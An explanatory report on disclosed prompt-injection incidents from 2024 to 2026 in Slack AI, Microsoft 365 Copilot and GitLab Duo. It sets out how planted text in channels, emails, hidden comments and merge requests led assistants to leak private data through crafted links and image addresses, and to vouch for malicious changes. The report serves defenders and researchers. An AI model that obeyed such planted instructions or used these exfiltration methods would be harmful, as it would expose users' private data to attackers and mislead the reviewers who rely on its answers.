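# Disclosed incidents of injected content passing through approved AI output, 2024–2026

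## How outside text reaches work that a person approves

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants. An attacker puts instructions in text that the model will later read, such as an email, a web page or a bug report, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. The attacker doesn't need access to the AI system, only the ability to write somewhere it will read. Specialists often call the attack "indirect" when the text comes from an outsider, to distinguish it from a user persuading a chatbot to break its own rules.

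Between 2024 and 2026, researchers, companies and victims disclosed a series of cases in which planted text, or links and code that resulted from it, reached users or live systems even though a person or a program had a chance to stop it. The injected payload is the planted text or code, in whatever form it arrives. Many of these cases were possible because the person who approved the work had not read the same text as the model that prepared it.

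### Why a model mixes up material and instructions

A language model receives text as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. The developer's standing instructions, the user's request and any document the software fetches are all part of that sequence.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into an ordinary web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. A language model has no separate channel for data. In one of David C's examples, a candidate hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring tool to approve it, and the model treats that line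 as an instruction. He thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never be fixed as thoroughly as SQL injection was, and he advises developers to limit what a deceived system can do.

To separate users' instructions from outside text, developers wrap each part of the text a model processes in tags that give its role, such as "user" or "tool output", and train models to give tool output less authority. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested how much those tags matter. The researchers trained small classifiers to read, from a model's internal states, which role the model assigned to each token. The training passages differed only in their tags, so the classifiers could learn only the tags' effect. The researchers then labelled every word of a conversation as the user's. In the open model they examined most closely, the classifiers still rated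 passages in the style of the model's own reasoning as 85% reasoning and 2% user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent (a model that can also act through software tools) leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most. A stranger's text that sounds like the user can therefore be given the user's authority, whatever its tag.

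Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, had already proposed a formal measure of this separation, and every model they tested fell short. Later models resist injected instructions better, but not completely. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ran from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are a poor guide to how often attacks succeed in ordinary use, because the contestants saw the conversation in advance and knew which action they had to trigger. Both models date from 2025, and the organisers have repeated the competition through August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026)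 still lists separating instructions from data as a key research problem, with the reservation "if attainable".

### Text that the normal display leaves out

Attackers can put instructions in plain view and hope that nobody reads that far. Hidden text is safer for them because programs read it but people looking at the normal display do not see it.

People often hide text for ordinary reasons. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code, anyone can write an "HTML comment", a marked passage that the site leaves out of the formatted page. GitHub explains how in *Basic writing and formatting syntax*, and projects use these comments for notes to people filling in a form. For *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 143 million GitHub issues (public bug reports and requests), proposed code changes and comments for hidden text, and found it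 in about 4.9 million. After two rounds of automatic sorting and a review by hand, 2,281 items remained that addressed AI agents. Only 43 of these were attacks, and two thirds of the 2,281 were notes that projects had left for their own agents.

Whether hidden text reaches a model depends on the program that fetches the page. Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, published a fake council page about bin collections with six instructions planted in it, then asked his own AI system about the bins. The software that converted the page to text dropped two of the instructions, including one in an HTML comment, and passed on the other four as ordinary text. Agents on GitHub mostly receive the raw text, so HTML comments usually reach them. Text extracted from a PDF can also include characters that the page does not show, as *CrackedPDFs* (2026) describes. Howard (2026), in *The Attack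 That Arrived as a Footnote*, added an invisible sixth problem to an algebra quiz and asked two assistants, Claude and Codex, for worked answers. Both noticed something odd about the document but still solved the extra problem.

### One bug report from start to finish

The following case is hypothetical. A small company publishes a photo-editing program and lets anyone report faults on its public page. A stranger correctly reports that the program crashes on very large pictures. Below the visible text, the stranger adds an HTML comment asking any AI assistant that handles the report to recommend a repaired version and link to a download the stranger controls.

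Ruth, who maintains the program, opens the report in her browser and sees only the description of the crash. She asks her assistant to summarise the report and draft an answer. The assistant's software fetches the raw text, including the comment, and puts it in the same input as her request. The model now has two requests and may follow both. If it does, Ruth gets an accurate summary and a polite draft that thanks the reporter, confirms the crash and points to the repaired version.

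Ruth checks the draft and sees that its description of the crash matches the report. She does not recognise the link, but a colleague may have posted a fix, or the assistant may have found it among the project's files. She sends the reply, which appears under the company's name, and other people with the same crash download the stranger's file.

The stranger did not break into any system. If the stranger had posted the link openly, readers would have seen a stranger's name beside it, but Ruth's approval put the company's name there instead.

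### Pull requests, build services, tokens and MCP

Ruth's assistant only writes text. Other assistants can change a project, and how far a change travels depends on some ordinary machinery.

Programmers on a shared project usually propose a change before it takes effect. GitHub calls this proposal a pull request, and GitLab, a similar site, calls it a merge request. It shows the other programmers which lines the change would add or remove. Once someone accepts the proposal, the site merges the change into the project.

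A build service compiles, tests or packages code automatically when someone proposes or accepts a change, a practice called continuous integration (CI). Some projects now run AI agents inside the build service to label new issues or comment on pull requests. Nakibly and Babo point out that these agents often hold passwords and other secrets, and that anyone with an account can trigger many of them by opening an issue.

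An access token is a credential that lets a program act on an account with set permissions, such as reading private files or publishing a new version. Anyone who copies the token can do the same until it expires or its owner cancels it.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI assistants to outside tools and data. A user who connects a GitHub account this way can ask the assistant to read issues, open files and propose changes. The assistant then reads strangers' text and the user's private files through the same connection.

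### Where a review can stop a payload

A review point is a moment when a person or program could stop the payload. The five review points are input, tool call, output, merge and release. Few systems have all five, and each point gives the reviewer a different, partial view.

Outside text can be checked before the model reads it. A person looking at the formatted page cannot see a hidden comment, though it is visible in the source view. A program can remove all comments. Nakibly and Babo replayed their 43 attacks against five models; one small, fast model carried out 19% of them, and no model carried out any once the comments were removed. But removing comments also deletes the notes that projects leave for their own agents, and it does not stop visible instructions. Searching for suspicious phrases works badly. When Nakibly and Babo searched a month of GitHub text for 3,721 phrases, 116 of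 the 123 candidates left after a first clean-up were false alarms, many of them people discussing prompt injection.

The next point of approval comes when an agent proposes an action, such as opening a file or sending a message. Many assistants first ask the user to allow it, a step called tool-call confirmation. The user sees the proposed action but not necessarily the sentence that prompted it, and the action may look like part of the job. In one of the competition scenarios that Dziemian and colleagues describe, the user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and the planted text tells the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read. A user can also give standing approval through a setting such as "Always Allow", after which the assistant stops asking.

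Ruth reviewed the output and could see every word of the draft, but not which words came from the stranger. A finished answer also does not show what an agent did along the way. In most scenarios, Dziemian and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the final answer also concealed it, reasoning that users mostly see that answer and that the logs of an agent's actions are too long for people to inspect. Checking for accuracy would not have been enough in Howard's case either, because the algebra in his answer sheets was correct.

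In many projects, the merge is the most careful of the five checks because reviewers see a code change line by line, but it still depends on what the screen shows. James Fuller, a contributor to the download tool curl, tested his colleagues by replacing one letter in a web address with a look-alike from another alphabet, as part of a larger clean-up. No reviewer or automatic test flagged it, according to *Detecting malicious Unicode*, a post from the curl project. The review site had marked the line as changed, but the two versions looked the same. The problem is older than AI assistants. GitHub's *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* (2021) introduced an alert for characters that make code read one way to a person and run another way. GitHub (2025) added an alert for invisible characters, noting that AI in particular may interpret a file containing them differently from how it looks.

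Release sends a finished version to users. At this step, a reviewer can compare the package with the code that the project approved, if someone keeps a reliable record of both. Users see little more than a version number and a publisher's name. An outsider who has obtained a publishing token can skip the merge review, because the token proves only that the account has permission, not who is using it.

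### Attacks, demonstrations and planted tests

The evidence in disclosed cases comes from attacks in the wild, demonstrations and planted tests. In an attack in the wild, an unauthorised party affects real projects or users. In a demonstration, researchers attack their own accounts, or accounts whose owners have consented, and report the result to the vendor. In a planted test, someone hides an instruction to find out who passes on AI output without reading it. For example, a teacher might add an invisible line to an essay question that makes an AI-written essay mention something absurd.

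The line between an attack and a test is not always clear, since an attacker can claim to be testing. Nakibly and Babo classified their findings by who would be harmed. They excluded owners testing their own projects and harmless probes openly marked as tests. They counted any probe that sent data to an outside collection service as an attack because the service could receive real secrets, even though researchers favour such services. Six of the 43 attacks were of this kind, and some may be the work of researchers seeking rewards.

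A researcher who finds a flaw normally reports it to the vendor in private, gives the vendor time to confirm and repair it, and then publishes. The flaw may also be numbered in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The order varies, and the curl project published first. GitHub replied the same day that it was working on a fix, according to an update to *detecting malicious unicode* (2025). Dziemian and colleagues gave each company the attacks on its own models and published only 95 that had worked on an open model and on no closed one. These disclosures show that an attack was possible when the researchers tried it. Usually only the vendor's logs can show whether anyone else had used the flaw.

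Public collections of AI incidents do not always separate researchers' demonstrations from attacks that caused harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that distinguishes an "AI incident", in which an AI system leads to actual harm, from an "AI hazard", in which harm is plausible. Language models assign these labels from news reports (OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*). The monitor labels its entry on GitLab Duo, a coding assistant, an "AI incident", with an AI-generated explanation that the attacks caused harm, although the attackers were researchers (OECD's *GitLab Duo AI Vulnerability Exposes Source Code and Confidential Data*). The AI Incident Database includes *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), in which the security company Invariant Labs describes an attack on repositories set up for the purpose. Counting such entries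 as thefts would overstate the harm, but they are still evidence of attacks that work on real products.

To judge a case, a reader therefore needs to know what somebody planted and where, what the AI did with it, who or what reviewed the result, and why that review failed. The reader also needs to know what the documented harm was and what the vendor or project changed afterwards. Demonstrations normally have no documented harm, even when the researchers extracted a lot of private data from their own accounts.

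## Slack AI and Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2024

In August 2024, researchers disclosed attacks on Slack AI and Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answer questions about a company's own messages and files. In both attacks, planted text led the assistant to include a link in its answer, and clicking the link sent private data to the attacker. Only the user reviewed the answer, and the click was the only approval. Some other attacks, such as the later one on GitLab Duo, leak data as soon as the answer is displayed, without a click.

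### How one user's message changed another user's answer

Slack is a workplace chat program where people write in channels that are either public (open to everyone in the company's workspace) or private (open only to invited members). Slack AI, then a paid add-on, answers questions about these messages. It searches for messages that seem relevant to a question and sends them to the model with the question. The search covers the user's private channels and all public channels, including those the user has never joined.

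PromptArmor, a company that looks for security flaws in AI products, gives a first-hand account of the attack in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*. It put an API key (a secret code that identifies a program to an online service) in a private channel with one member. Then, playing the attacker, it created a public channel, also with one member, and posted a message that mentioned the key and contained instructions for answering anyone who asked about it. The attacker did not know the key and could not open the private channel.

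When the user asked Slack AI for the key, the search found both messages and the model received them together. Following the attacker's instructions, the model replied with what looked like an error message and a link for signing in again, instead of the key. The link's address contained the key. If the user clicked the link, the browser would send that address to the attacker's server, and the attacker could read the key in the server's logs.

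Slack's access rules worked as designed. Slack says on its help page that its AI features use only data that the person asking can already see, and this user had access to both channels. The attacker did not need to open the private channel, because the user's browser would send them the key. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) stressed in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection* that the key was only an example and that the same trick could put other private details from Slack into a link.

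PromptArmor also demonstrated a simpler attack, in which the link led to a site the attacker controlled but carried no stolen data. The planted message referred to a colleague of the victim, such as their manager. When the victim asked for that colleague's messages, the answer included the attacker's link, again with an invitation to sign in.

### What the citations left out

In an older version of the help page, Slack told users that results included citations to the source message, and that they could select a citation to verify the answer.

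In the API-key demonstration, the answer's only citation led to the user's own private channel, where the key was stored. The error text and the link came from the attacker's message, which Slack AI did not cite. PromptArmor argues that a correct answer would cite every message that contributed to it. An ordinary search would not have helped much either, because the attacker's message did not appear on the first page of results. In the phishing demonstration, the citation did lead to the attacker's channel, and PromptArmor concluded that Slack AI's choice of citations depended partly on chance.

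At the DEF CON hacker conference the same month, Michael Bargury presented a set of attacks on Microsoft's Copilot. Willison's *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* describes a video of one attack, in which Copilot displays the attacker's information next to an incorrect reference to a source document. The reference would have given a reader who did not open the document more reason to believe the answer.

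### Slack's first reply and its patch

PromptArmor reported the problem on 14 August. Slack asked for more information the next day, and PromptArmor sent videos and screenshots and said it intended to publish. On 19 August Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient. It argued that the information in the first video was in a public channel, and that letting every member of a workspace search public channels was "intended behavior".

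Slack's reply correctly described its rule for public channels, but PromptArmor's complaint was that text in a public channel could control an answer containing private data. Willison took the reply as a sign that Slack did not yet understand the problem. Slack's staff had also treated a citation as proof that the information was public, but in PromptArmor's published screenshots the citation leads to the private channel. PromptArmor quotes the reply without explaining this discrepancy.

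PromptArmor published its account on 20 August, and Slack (2024) dates its patch to the same day. In a statement on 21 August, Slack described a scenario in which "under very limited and specific circumstances" someone with an account in the same workspace could phish users for certain data. It did not explain what the patch changed. According to SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*, Slack did not directly confirm that this was the flaw PromptArmor had found, although the statement mentions a researcher's blog post of 20 August.

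"Limited" fairly describes what PromptArmor tested. The attacker needed an account in the workspace, and the victim had to ask a question that brought up the planted message and then click. However, on the day PromptArmor made its report, Slack extended Slack AI to uploaded files and connected Google Drive documents. PromptArmor warned that an outsider could now hide instructions in a PDF and wait for an employee to upload it. It had finished testing before the change and had not tried this, but thought it very likely to work. Salesforce, Slack's owner, did not answer SC Media's question about planted files.

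Slack now lists "URL filtering to prevent phishing attacks" among the protections for its AI features. The filter stays on even if a customer turns off the optional content filters, according to Slack's guide to these protections. Slack has also become more cautious about citations, and now tells users on its help page that answers "may include" them.

### Private email inside an ordinary-looking link

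Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant for Microsoft's office programs that can search a user's emails and documents. *Microsoft Copilot*, a post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on his blog Embrace The Red, describes an attack on it. The attacker did not need an account at the victim's company because an email was enough, and a shared document would also work.

The email contained instructions for Copilot. When the user asked about the email, Copilot followed the instructions and searched the user's mailbox for another message without asking for confirmation. It then wrote that message's contents into a link's address, using characters that the screen does not display. The user saw a normal link with an invitation to click it. Clicking it would send the address to the attacker's server, and the attacker could decode the hidden part. In his demonstrations for Microsoft, Rehberger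 extracted sales figures and Slack sign-in codes.

Rehberger adds that an attacker could write the instructions to take effect only when a particular person uses Copilot on the email. A colleague who used Copilot on the same email first might get a harmless summary.

Rehberger reported part of the method to Microsoft on 17 January 2024, and the company closed the report a day later as low severity. He objected that the flaw would be serious as one step in a longer attack. On 10 February he sent Microsoft the complete attack, and three days later the company opened an internal case. In April he told Microsoft that he planned to present it at a conference. Microsoft asked him to wait until the end of May, and he did. On 16 May the company was still working on a comprehensive fix, but by 2 July his demonstration no longer worked. He presented the attack publicly on 24 August.

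Microsoft had therefore blocked the attack well before Rehberger published it, while Slack released its patch on the day PromptArmor published. How Microsoft did so is less clear. Rehberger had recommended that Copilot stop displaying invisible characters, stop using tools automatically and, ideally, stop showing clickable links. By August he had not seen Copilot turn addresses into links for some months, which fits the last recommendation, but prompt injection itself still worked. He asked Microsoft for details so that other companies could learn from the fix, but got no reply.

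In a later article on its defences, Microsoft (2025) reports that it blocked "the generation of certain untrusted links" after Rehberger found a leak through images. The article does not mention his hidden-link attack, so it may describe a different change. As David C advises, Microsoft tries to limit damage by blocking the ways data can leave, using fixed rules where possible.

Copilot later displayed ordinary links only if they led to approved internal addresses, but researchers disclosed a way around that rule, which Willison (2025) discussed in June 2025. According to Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, Rehberger reported new leaks from Copilot in October 2025, and Microsoft fixed them on 5 March 2026.

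### Whether there were real victims

Both cases were demonstrations, and neither has a known victim. Slack reported "no evidence at this time of unauthorized access to customer data". This is some evidence that no attack occurred, because Slack could search public channels for planted messages. But any theft would have happened on the attacker's server, which Slack could not see. According to Slack's current help page, the company does not store search answers on its servers. If that was already true in 2024, Slack's investigators could not have checked old answers for suspicious links.

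Neither Rehberger's account nor Microsoft's 2025 article contains a comparable statement about Copilot or mentions a victim. Rehberger's account does not state whether Microsoft searched for earlier uses of the method.

Secondary accounts make the Copilot case sound worse than the Slack AI case, although there is no evidence of actual harm in either. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Exposes User Data Risks* opens by describing a flaw that "allowed attackers to steal" sensitive information, which a hurried reader could take to mean that thefts had occurred. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data* (2024) calls the case a "realized" attack, while OECD's *Slack AI Vulnerability Exposes Private Channel Data* (2024) describes a "clear risk" of harm.

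### What a careful user could have noticed

The best clue in both cases was that the answer did not fit the question. Someone who asked Slack AI for a key got an error message, and someone who asked Copilot about an email got a link to click for details. A cautious Slack user could have ignored the link and opened the citation instead, which would have led to their own note with the key and required no sign-in. They would still not have learned that somebody had planted a message.

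The link's address was the other clue. In PromptArmor's example, a user who rested the mouse pointer on the link could see an unfamiliar website and the key in plain text. In the Copilot attack, the website was visible but the stolen text was not. Rehberger notes that something looks wrong when one rests the pointer on his sample link, but a user who checked only for private information in the visible address would have found none. The safe test was whether the user recognised the website, which is hard to apply consistently because people often follow links to unfamiliar sites. On a phone, they can't rest a pointer on a link at all.

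The phishing link came from the company's own assistant, in reply to a question the user had just asked, so the usual advice to distrust unexpected messages from strangers did not cover it. As with Ruth's draft, the reply did not show that a stranger had contributed to it.

Microsoft has since added a check that runs when a user clicks a link in a Copilot answer. Miller (2025), in *Defender for Office 365 Protects M365 Copilot Chat*, reports that users see a warning if the link leads to a questionable site. Microsoft describes this as a check of the address's reputation, and it covers customers who do not pay for the company's separate link protection. The warning gives users information they cannot get from the answer's text, but an attacker's new website may not have a bad reputation yet.

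In guidance for organisations that build AI systems, Microsoft describes asking the user to verify risky actions as the "last line of defense". Its 2025 article gives an example from Outlook, where Copilot can draft an email but the user must approve the text and send it. The Outlook user can read everything that will leave the company, but the user in Rehberger's demonstration could not, and had no reason to think that clicking a link would send anything.

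## GitLab Duo, 2024 to 2025

GitLab Duo is GitLab's built-in AI assistant. Programmers can ask it about a file, a merge request or an issue (a bug report or task) in a chat window, and they can have it review a proposed change. Between March 2024 and June 2025, outside researchers sent GitLab a series of reports showing that text written by strangers could steer Duo. In the earliest report, private text leaked through a link that the user had to click, as with Slack AI. By February 2025 researchers had found a way to make the user's browser send private code without a click. In June 2025 another researcher got Duo to publish confidential information in a review that anyone could read.

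### Private issues behind a link

GitLab takes reports of flaws through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for security researchers. On 15 March 2024, a researcher with the username joaxcar described two attacks in a report titled *Prompt injection in combination with markdown links in Duo Chat*. In both, the attacker commented on a public issue and relied on a victim later asking Duo about that issue.

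The smaller attack targeted an internal comment, a note under the same issue that outsiders cannot see. In a comment, the attacker told Duo to collect any secrets from the discussion and put them in the address of a link. The larger attack targeted an issue in a private project that the attacker could not open. The attacker planted a comment that gave the issue's address and told Duo to use its issue-reading tool. Duo opened the issue with the victim's permissions and offered the victim a link to a supposed fuller summary. Clicking the link sent the issue's text, which included a test token, to a website outside GitLab.

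The instructions worked about one time in three, and the attack on the private project needed two questions from the victim. However, a comment can stay under an issue, so the attack can be repeated whenever a team member asks Duo about that issue. GitLab scored the flaw's severity 6.4 out of 10 and classed it as hard to exploit, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 5.7 and classed it as easy, according to GCVE's *CVE-2024-3303* (2025).

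In the report, joaxcar distinguished two faults. Duo treated comments as instructions, which was probably hard to fix. It also wrote links to any website, which GitLab could fix without changing the model. GitLab could stop turning addresses into clickable links, allow links only to approved websites, or warn users before they left the site. All three fixes apply after the model has written its answer, so they work even when it has followed the attacker's instructions.

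GitLab reserved a CVE number for the flaw on 4 April 2024. GitLab (2025) announced a patch on 12 February 2025, almost eleven months after the report.

### Two versions of one comment

Four weeks after the first report, joaxcar sent another, *AI features reads unsanitized content when handling descriptions and comments* (2024), which explains why a careful user could not have caught the planted text. According to this report, GitLab showed people comments that had passed through a sanitiser, a program that strips dangerous code from text before a browser displays it. Duo received the original comments, including anything the sanitiser had removed.

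An attacker did not need a GitLab account, because projects can accept bug reports by email and GitLab turns each message into an issue. In joaxcar's test, an email with hidden instructions became an issue that looked clean. When the victim asked Duo for a summary, Duo replied that the user had to accept some terms before using the feature, and supplied a link. In another test, hidden text almost always made GitLab's summary feature show only an animated image from an outside website.

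joaxcar asked GitLab only to have Duo read the same text as the user, so that any prompt injection would at least be visible. GitLab (2024) released a patch on 25 September 2024 and scored the flaw 3.1. Its announcement does not explain what changed in the text that Duo receives, and within five months another team had reported that hidden text still reached Duo.

### How an image carried private code away

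Legit Security, which sells security tools for software development, published *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft* on 22 May 2025. It had reported the attack to GitLab on 12 February, the day GitLab announced its patch for joaxcar's private-issue leak. Duo ran on Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

Legit planted instructions in source code, commit messages, and the descriptions and comments of merge requests and issues. Duo gathers everything on the page to answer well, and it followed the instructions in all of these places.

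Several methods hid the text from people, including white letters on a white page. Under the remedy joaxcar had proposed, Duo would have read only the sanitised version of each comment, but it would still have read instructions written this way. White letters are harmless text, so a sanitiser has no reason to remove them.

In Legit's main demonstration, the attacker hid instructions in the source code of a merge request for a public project. The victim, a programmer also working on a private iOS app, asked Duo an ordinary question about one of the public files. Duo read the file, including the hidden instructions, and then used its merge request tool to read a merge request in the private project, which the victim did not need to have on screen. Duo could do this because it works with the permissions of whoever is asking. It converted the private code changes into a string of characters,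 added the string to the address of an image on the attacker's server, and put the image in its answer.

A web page contains the addresses of its pictures, and the browser requests each picture from the server at its address. When the victim's browser tried to display Duo's answer, it sent the attacker's server the full address, including the private code, even if the server had no picture. Legit took the string from the request, reversed the conversion and recovered the code.

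The instructions named one particular private merge request, so a real attacker would have needed to know the private project's name, as in joaxcar's attack. The rest of the address is just a number, which is easy to work out. A former employee or contractor might know the project's name, and a stranger might guess it, but nobody could use this method to search all of a company's projects blindly.

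Leaks through images were already well known. Willison, in *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft*, a short post that takes its title from Legit's article, calls this "yet another example" of a classic attack. GitLab also had a hint in April 2024, when joaxcar showed an external image appearing in one of its AI summaries, although that report does not mention using images to send data out.

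### Why the sanitiser let the image through

GitLab passed Duo's answers through DOMPurify, a widely used sanitiser that mainly prevents cross-site scripting, an attack in which someone gets another person's browser to run a script. Images are not scripts, so DOMPurify leaves them in place by default, along with forms and links. That default suits most websites, but on GitLab a stranger could make Duo write an image address with private text attached, and DOMPurify did not restrict where addresses led.

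The browser should not have treated the image as part of the page. Duo's chat window displayed each line of an answer as the model produced it. Duo formats its answers in Markdown, a simple notation for links, headings and code samples, and the chat software converts this into HTML, the language of web pages. HTML inside a code sample should appear as text. However, software that converts an answer line by line may misidentify where a code sample begins or ends, because the rest of the answer has not arrived, and pass the HTML to the browser as part of the page. Legit noticed the fault when a word in one of Duo's answers changed style while the answer was still arriving. Its researchers then experimented and found wording that triggered the fault reliably.

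Willison describes the streaming fault as a way around the filter, but Legit reports that the filter ran and let the image pass because its default rules did not forbid images. The difference affects the repair. If GitLab had only waited for the complete answer before converting it, the software would have recognised code samples correctly, but any image that reached the page by another route would still have sent its data.

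The user could also review the answer. In the March 2024 attack, a suspicious user could decline to click the link. In Legit's attack, the browser sent the code in a request as it displayed the answer, so the user could not read the answer in time to stop it. An attentive user might have noticed a broken image or odd text and reported it, which could have helped the next victim.

The tool call was an earlier and better point at which to stop the attack. The victim had asked about a public file, but Duo called a tool to read a merge request in a private project. A confirmation prompt naming that project would have shown the victim that the action was unrelated to the question. Legit does not mention such a prompt in its account. As in the Slack incident, ordinary access rules did not block the request, because the victim had access to the private project.

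### An assistant reviewing its own instructions

People also use Duo to help decide whether a proposed change is safe. Legit found that hidden text could make Duo present a malicious merge request as safe. The hidden text could also make Duo include a malicious JavaScript package in the code it suggested, or describe a dangerous web address as safe, which could send the user to a fake login page.

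In a merge review, the reviewer has the most reason to doubt the author of the change. Duo read the author's code, description and comments as one body of text, so the author could include instructions about what verdict to give. A human reviewer who uses Duo for a second opinion may then believe the change has had two independent reviews, even though its author wrote part of one.

A human reviewer who reads the change line by line can still find the bad code, so the false verdict does little harm to projects that require such a reading. The danger is to projects where people read less closely because Duo has already approved the change. Legit's article is good evidence that the trick is possible, but it mentions the malicious merge request in only one line and gives no success rate.

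An output filter would not catch a sentence that wrongly calls a change safe, because the sentence contains no image, script or outside address. GitLab could instead change what text Duo reads or how much weight a project gives to Duo's opinion.

### The list of trusted websites

GitLab's fix restricted the addresses in Duo's answers. Legit describes it as blocking tags such as images and forms that point to websites outside gitlab.com. A note in the project's changelog (GitLab, 2025) lists slightly more trusted addresses, including GitLab's documentation site and the address of the customer's own installation, since many companies run GitLab on their own servers. GitLab released the change on 7 April 2025 in version 8.12.0 of duo-ui, the package that contains Duo's chat window.

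The rule works even if the model follows a hidden instruction, as does Microsoft's block on untrusted links in Copilot. In the March 2024 report, joaxcar had already suggested a list of approved websites.

GitLab's *fix*, the merge request that introduced the rule, includes test questions, one of which closely follows joaxcar's attack on a private issue. That is puzzling, because GitLab had announced in February that it had mitigated that attack, but did not say how. GitLab may have closed the leak in some other way and then added the trusted list as a second barrier, or the February patch may have been narrower than announced. Legit confirmed that its own attack no longer worked by the time it published.

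A list of trusted websites keeps data from leaving GitLab, but much of GitLab is public. If Duo writes private data on a public page, anyone who reads the page can see it, even though nothing was sent to an outside site.

### Reviews that published confidential information

When a user asks Duo to review a merge request, Duo reads with that user's permissions and posts its review as a comment on the merge request's page. Everyone who can open the page can see the comment. In a public project, that includes people without the user's permissions.

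On 16 May 2025, shortly before Legit's article appeared, a researcher with the username rogerace reported that Duo could leak information this way with no attacker involved. *Internal Note Leak From Gitlab Duo When Review Merge Request* (2025) describes reviews in which Duo publicly summarised the team's internal notes, either because a note seemed important, such as a warning to block the change, or because the user asked for a summary of the comments. The researcher was unsure whether to blame GitLab or a careless user, but pointed out that the feature's instructions contained no warning. GitLab treated it as a product flaw, and GCVE's *CVE-2025-4976* (2025) gives its publication date as 24 July.

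Two weeks later, on 1 June, rogerace described a case involving an attacker. *Invisible Prompt Injection Can Manipulate GitlabDuo Review for Merge Request* (2025) first showed that any earlier comment on a merge request could change how Duo reviewed it. When a comment asked for every paragraph to start with a set phrase, Duo wrote its review that way. The same technique could then extract confidential information.

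Merge requests often contain links to confidential issues. An outsider sees only the address, while a member of the team can open the issue. The planted comment contained instructions for Duo to look up the title of every linked issue and include it in the review, with the reason for the link. When a team member requested a review, Duo read the titles with that person's permissions and posted them in the review, where the attacker could see them by refreshing the page.

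The researcher also tested reviews without the planted comment. In these, Duo at most reminded the reader to check the linked issue, and it did not fetch the title. This comparison shows that the comment caused the leak.

Most of the comment was invisible because it used a notation that GitLab displayed as a short greeting. A team member who saw the full text might have deleted it. The researcher had reported this way of hiding text before, and GitLab had closed the report without treating it as a flaw. The researcher considered that decision fair, since at the time the trick only hid part of a comment. It later became one step in a longer attack, as did the behavior in Rehberger's first report on Copilot.

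Duo posted the review straight to the page, so the team member who requested it could not check it first, and the attacker could read it as soon as the requester could. If Duo had first shown the review to the requester in private, the requester would have had a chance to notice a confidential title. This step would also have caught some of the leaks in the report of 16 May.

The damage would usually have been small, because the attack exposed issue titles and Duo's explanation of the links, not the issues' full text. Still, a title can reveal a lot if it names an unpatched security hole. GitLab scored the flaw 3.5 and announced the patch on 12 November (GitLab, 2025), more than five months after the report.

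### Whether GitLab removed the underlying risk

Legit wrote in May 2025 that GitLab had confirmed fixing both the way Duo displayed HTML and the prompt injection. Techzine's *Vulnerability in GitLab assistant enabled code theft*, which relies partly on the news site Dark Reading, instead reports that GitLab fixed only the HTML display. According to the article, GitLab told Legit that it did not consider the rest a security issue, because the injected text did not directly give anyone unauthorised access or run any code.

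Legit is the better source for what GitLab told it. Legit reported that GitLab acknowledged the prompt injection as a security issue, which fits GitLab's earlier conduct. In September 2024, GitLab issued a patch and a CVE number for hidden instructions in comments, even though it rated that flaw as exposing no data. The two accounts may also describe different things, since GitLab could have accepted that hidden instructions that steal code are a security issue but declined to treat a misleading answer as one.

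The report of 1 June supports Techzine's view that the risk remained. Ten days after Legit's article, a hidden comment could still change what Duo did and make it disclose confidential information. According to GitLab's notes, the flaw dates from version 17.9, while MITRE's catalogue entry, *CVE-2025-6945* (2025), starts with 17.8, which was already current in February. Either way, the product contained the flaw when Legit published. Legit's claim was therefore correct for the attack it had demonstrated, but too broad for hidden instructions in Duo generally.

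The attack rogerace reported in June used the review feature instead of the chat window. The information stayed on GitLab's own site, where a rule about outside addresses had no effect. GitLab had closed the route used in the earlier stolen-code attack, and the June report does not show that the earlier attack still worked.

Tenable's *CVE-2025-2867* (2025) describes a similar flaw in GitLab Duo with Amazon Q, a version that works with Amazon's assistant for programmers. A specially written issue could lead it to expose project data to unauthorized users. GitLab patched the flaw in March 2025, between Legit's report and the release of the trusted list.

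Models still cannot reliably separate the material they read from instructions, which makes the flaw hard to repair. Techzine makes the repair sound easier by blaming Duo for not examining its input critically enough and saying the flaw has little to do with AI. Willison describes the dangerous combination as access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out. GitLab could not remove strangers' text or private data from Duo without removing much of its purpose, so the most practical choice was to block the ways data could leave, which meant finding each of them.

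### No known victims

All of these reports describe demonstrations. Both joaxcar and rogerace used separate accounts for the attacker and the victim. The planted text Willison quotes from Legit's article points to a private project under the name of Omer Mayraz, the Legit researcher who found the flaw. The source code that left GitLab belonged to the testers.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA adds a short assessment to many catalogue entries. It entered "none" under exploitation for joaxcar's private-issue leak and both of rogerace's reports. This is weak evidence that no exploitation occurred, because CISA made the assessments within about two days of each record's publication and, as with Slack AI, the vendor could not see data arriving on an attacker's server. Neither GitLab's patch announcements nor Legit's article mentions a victim or a search for earlier attacks.

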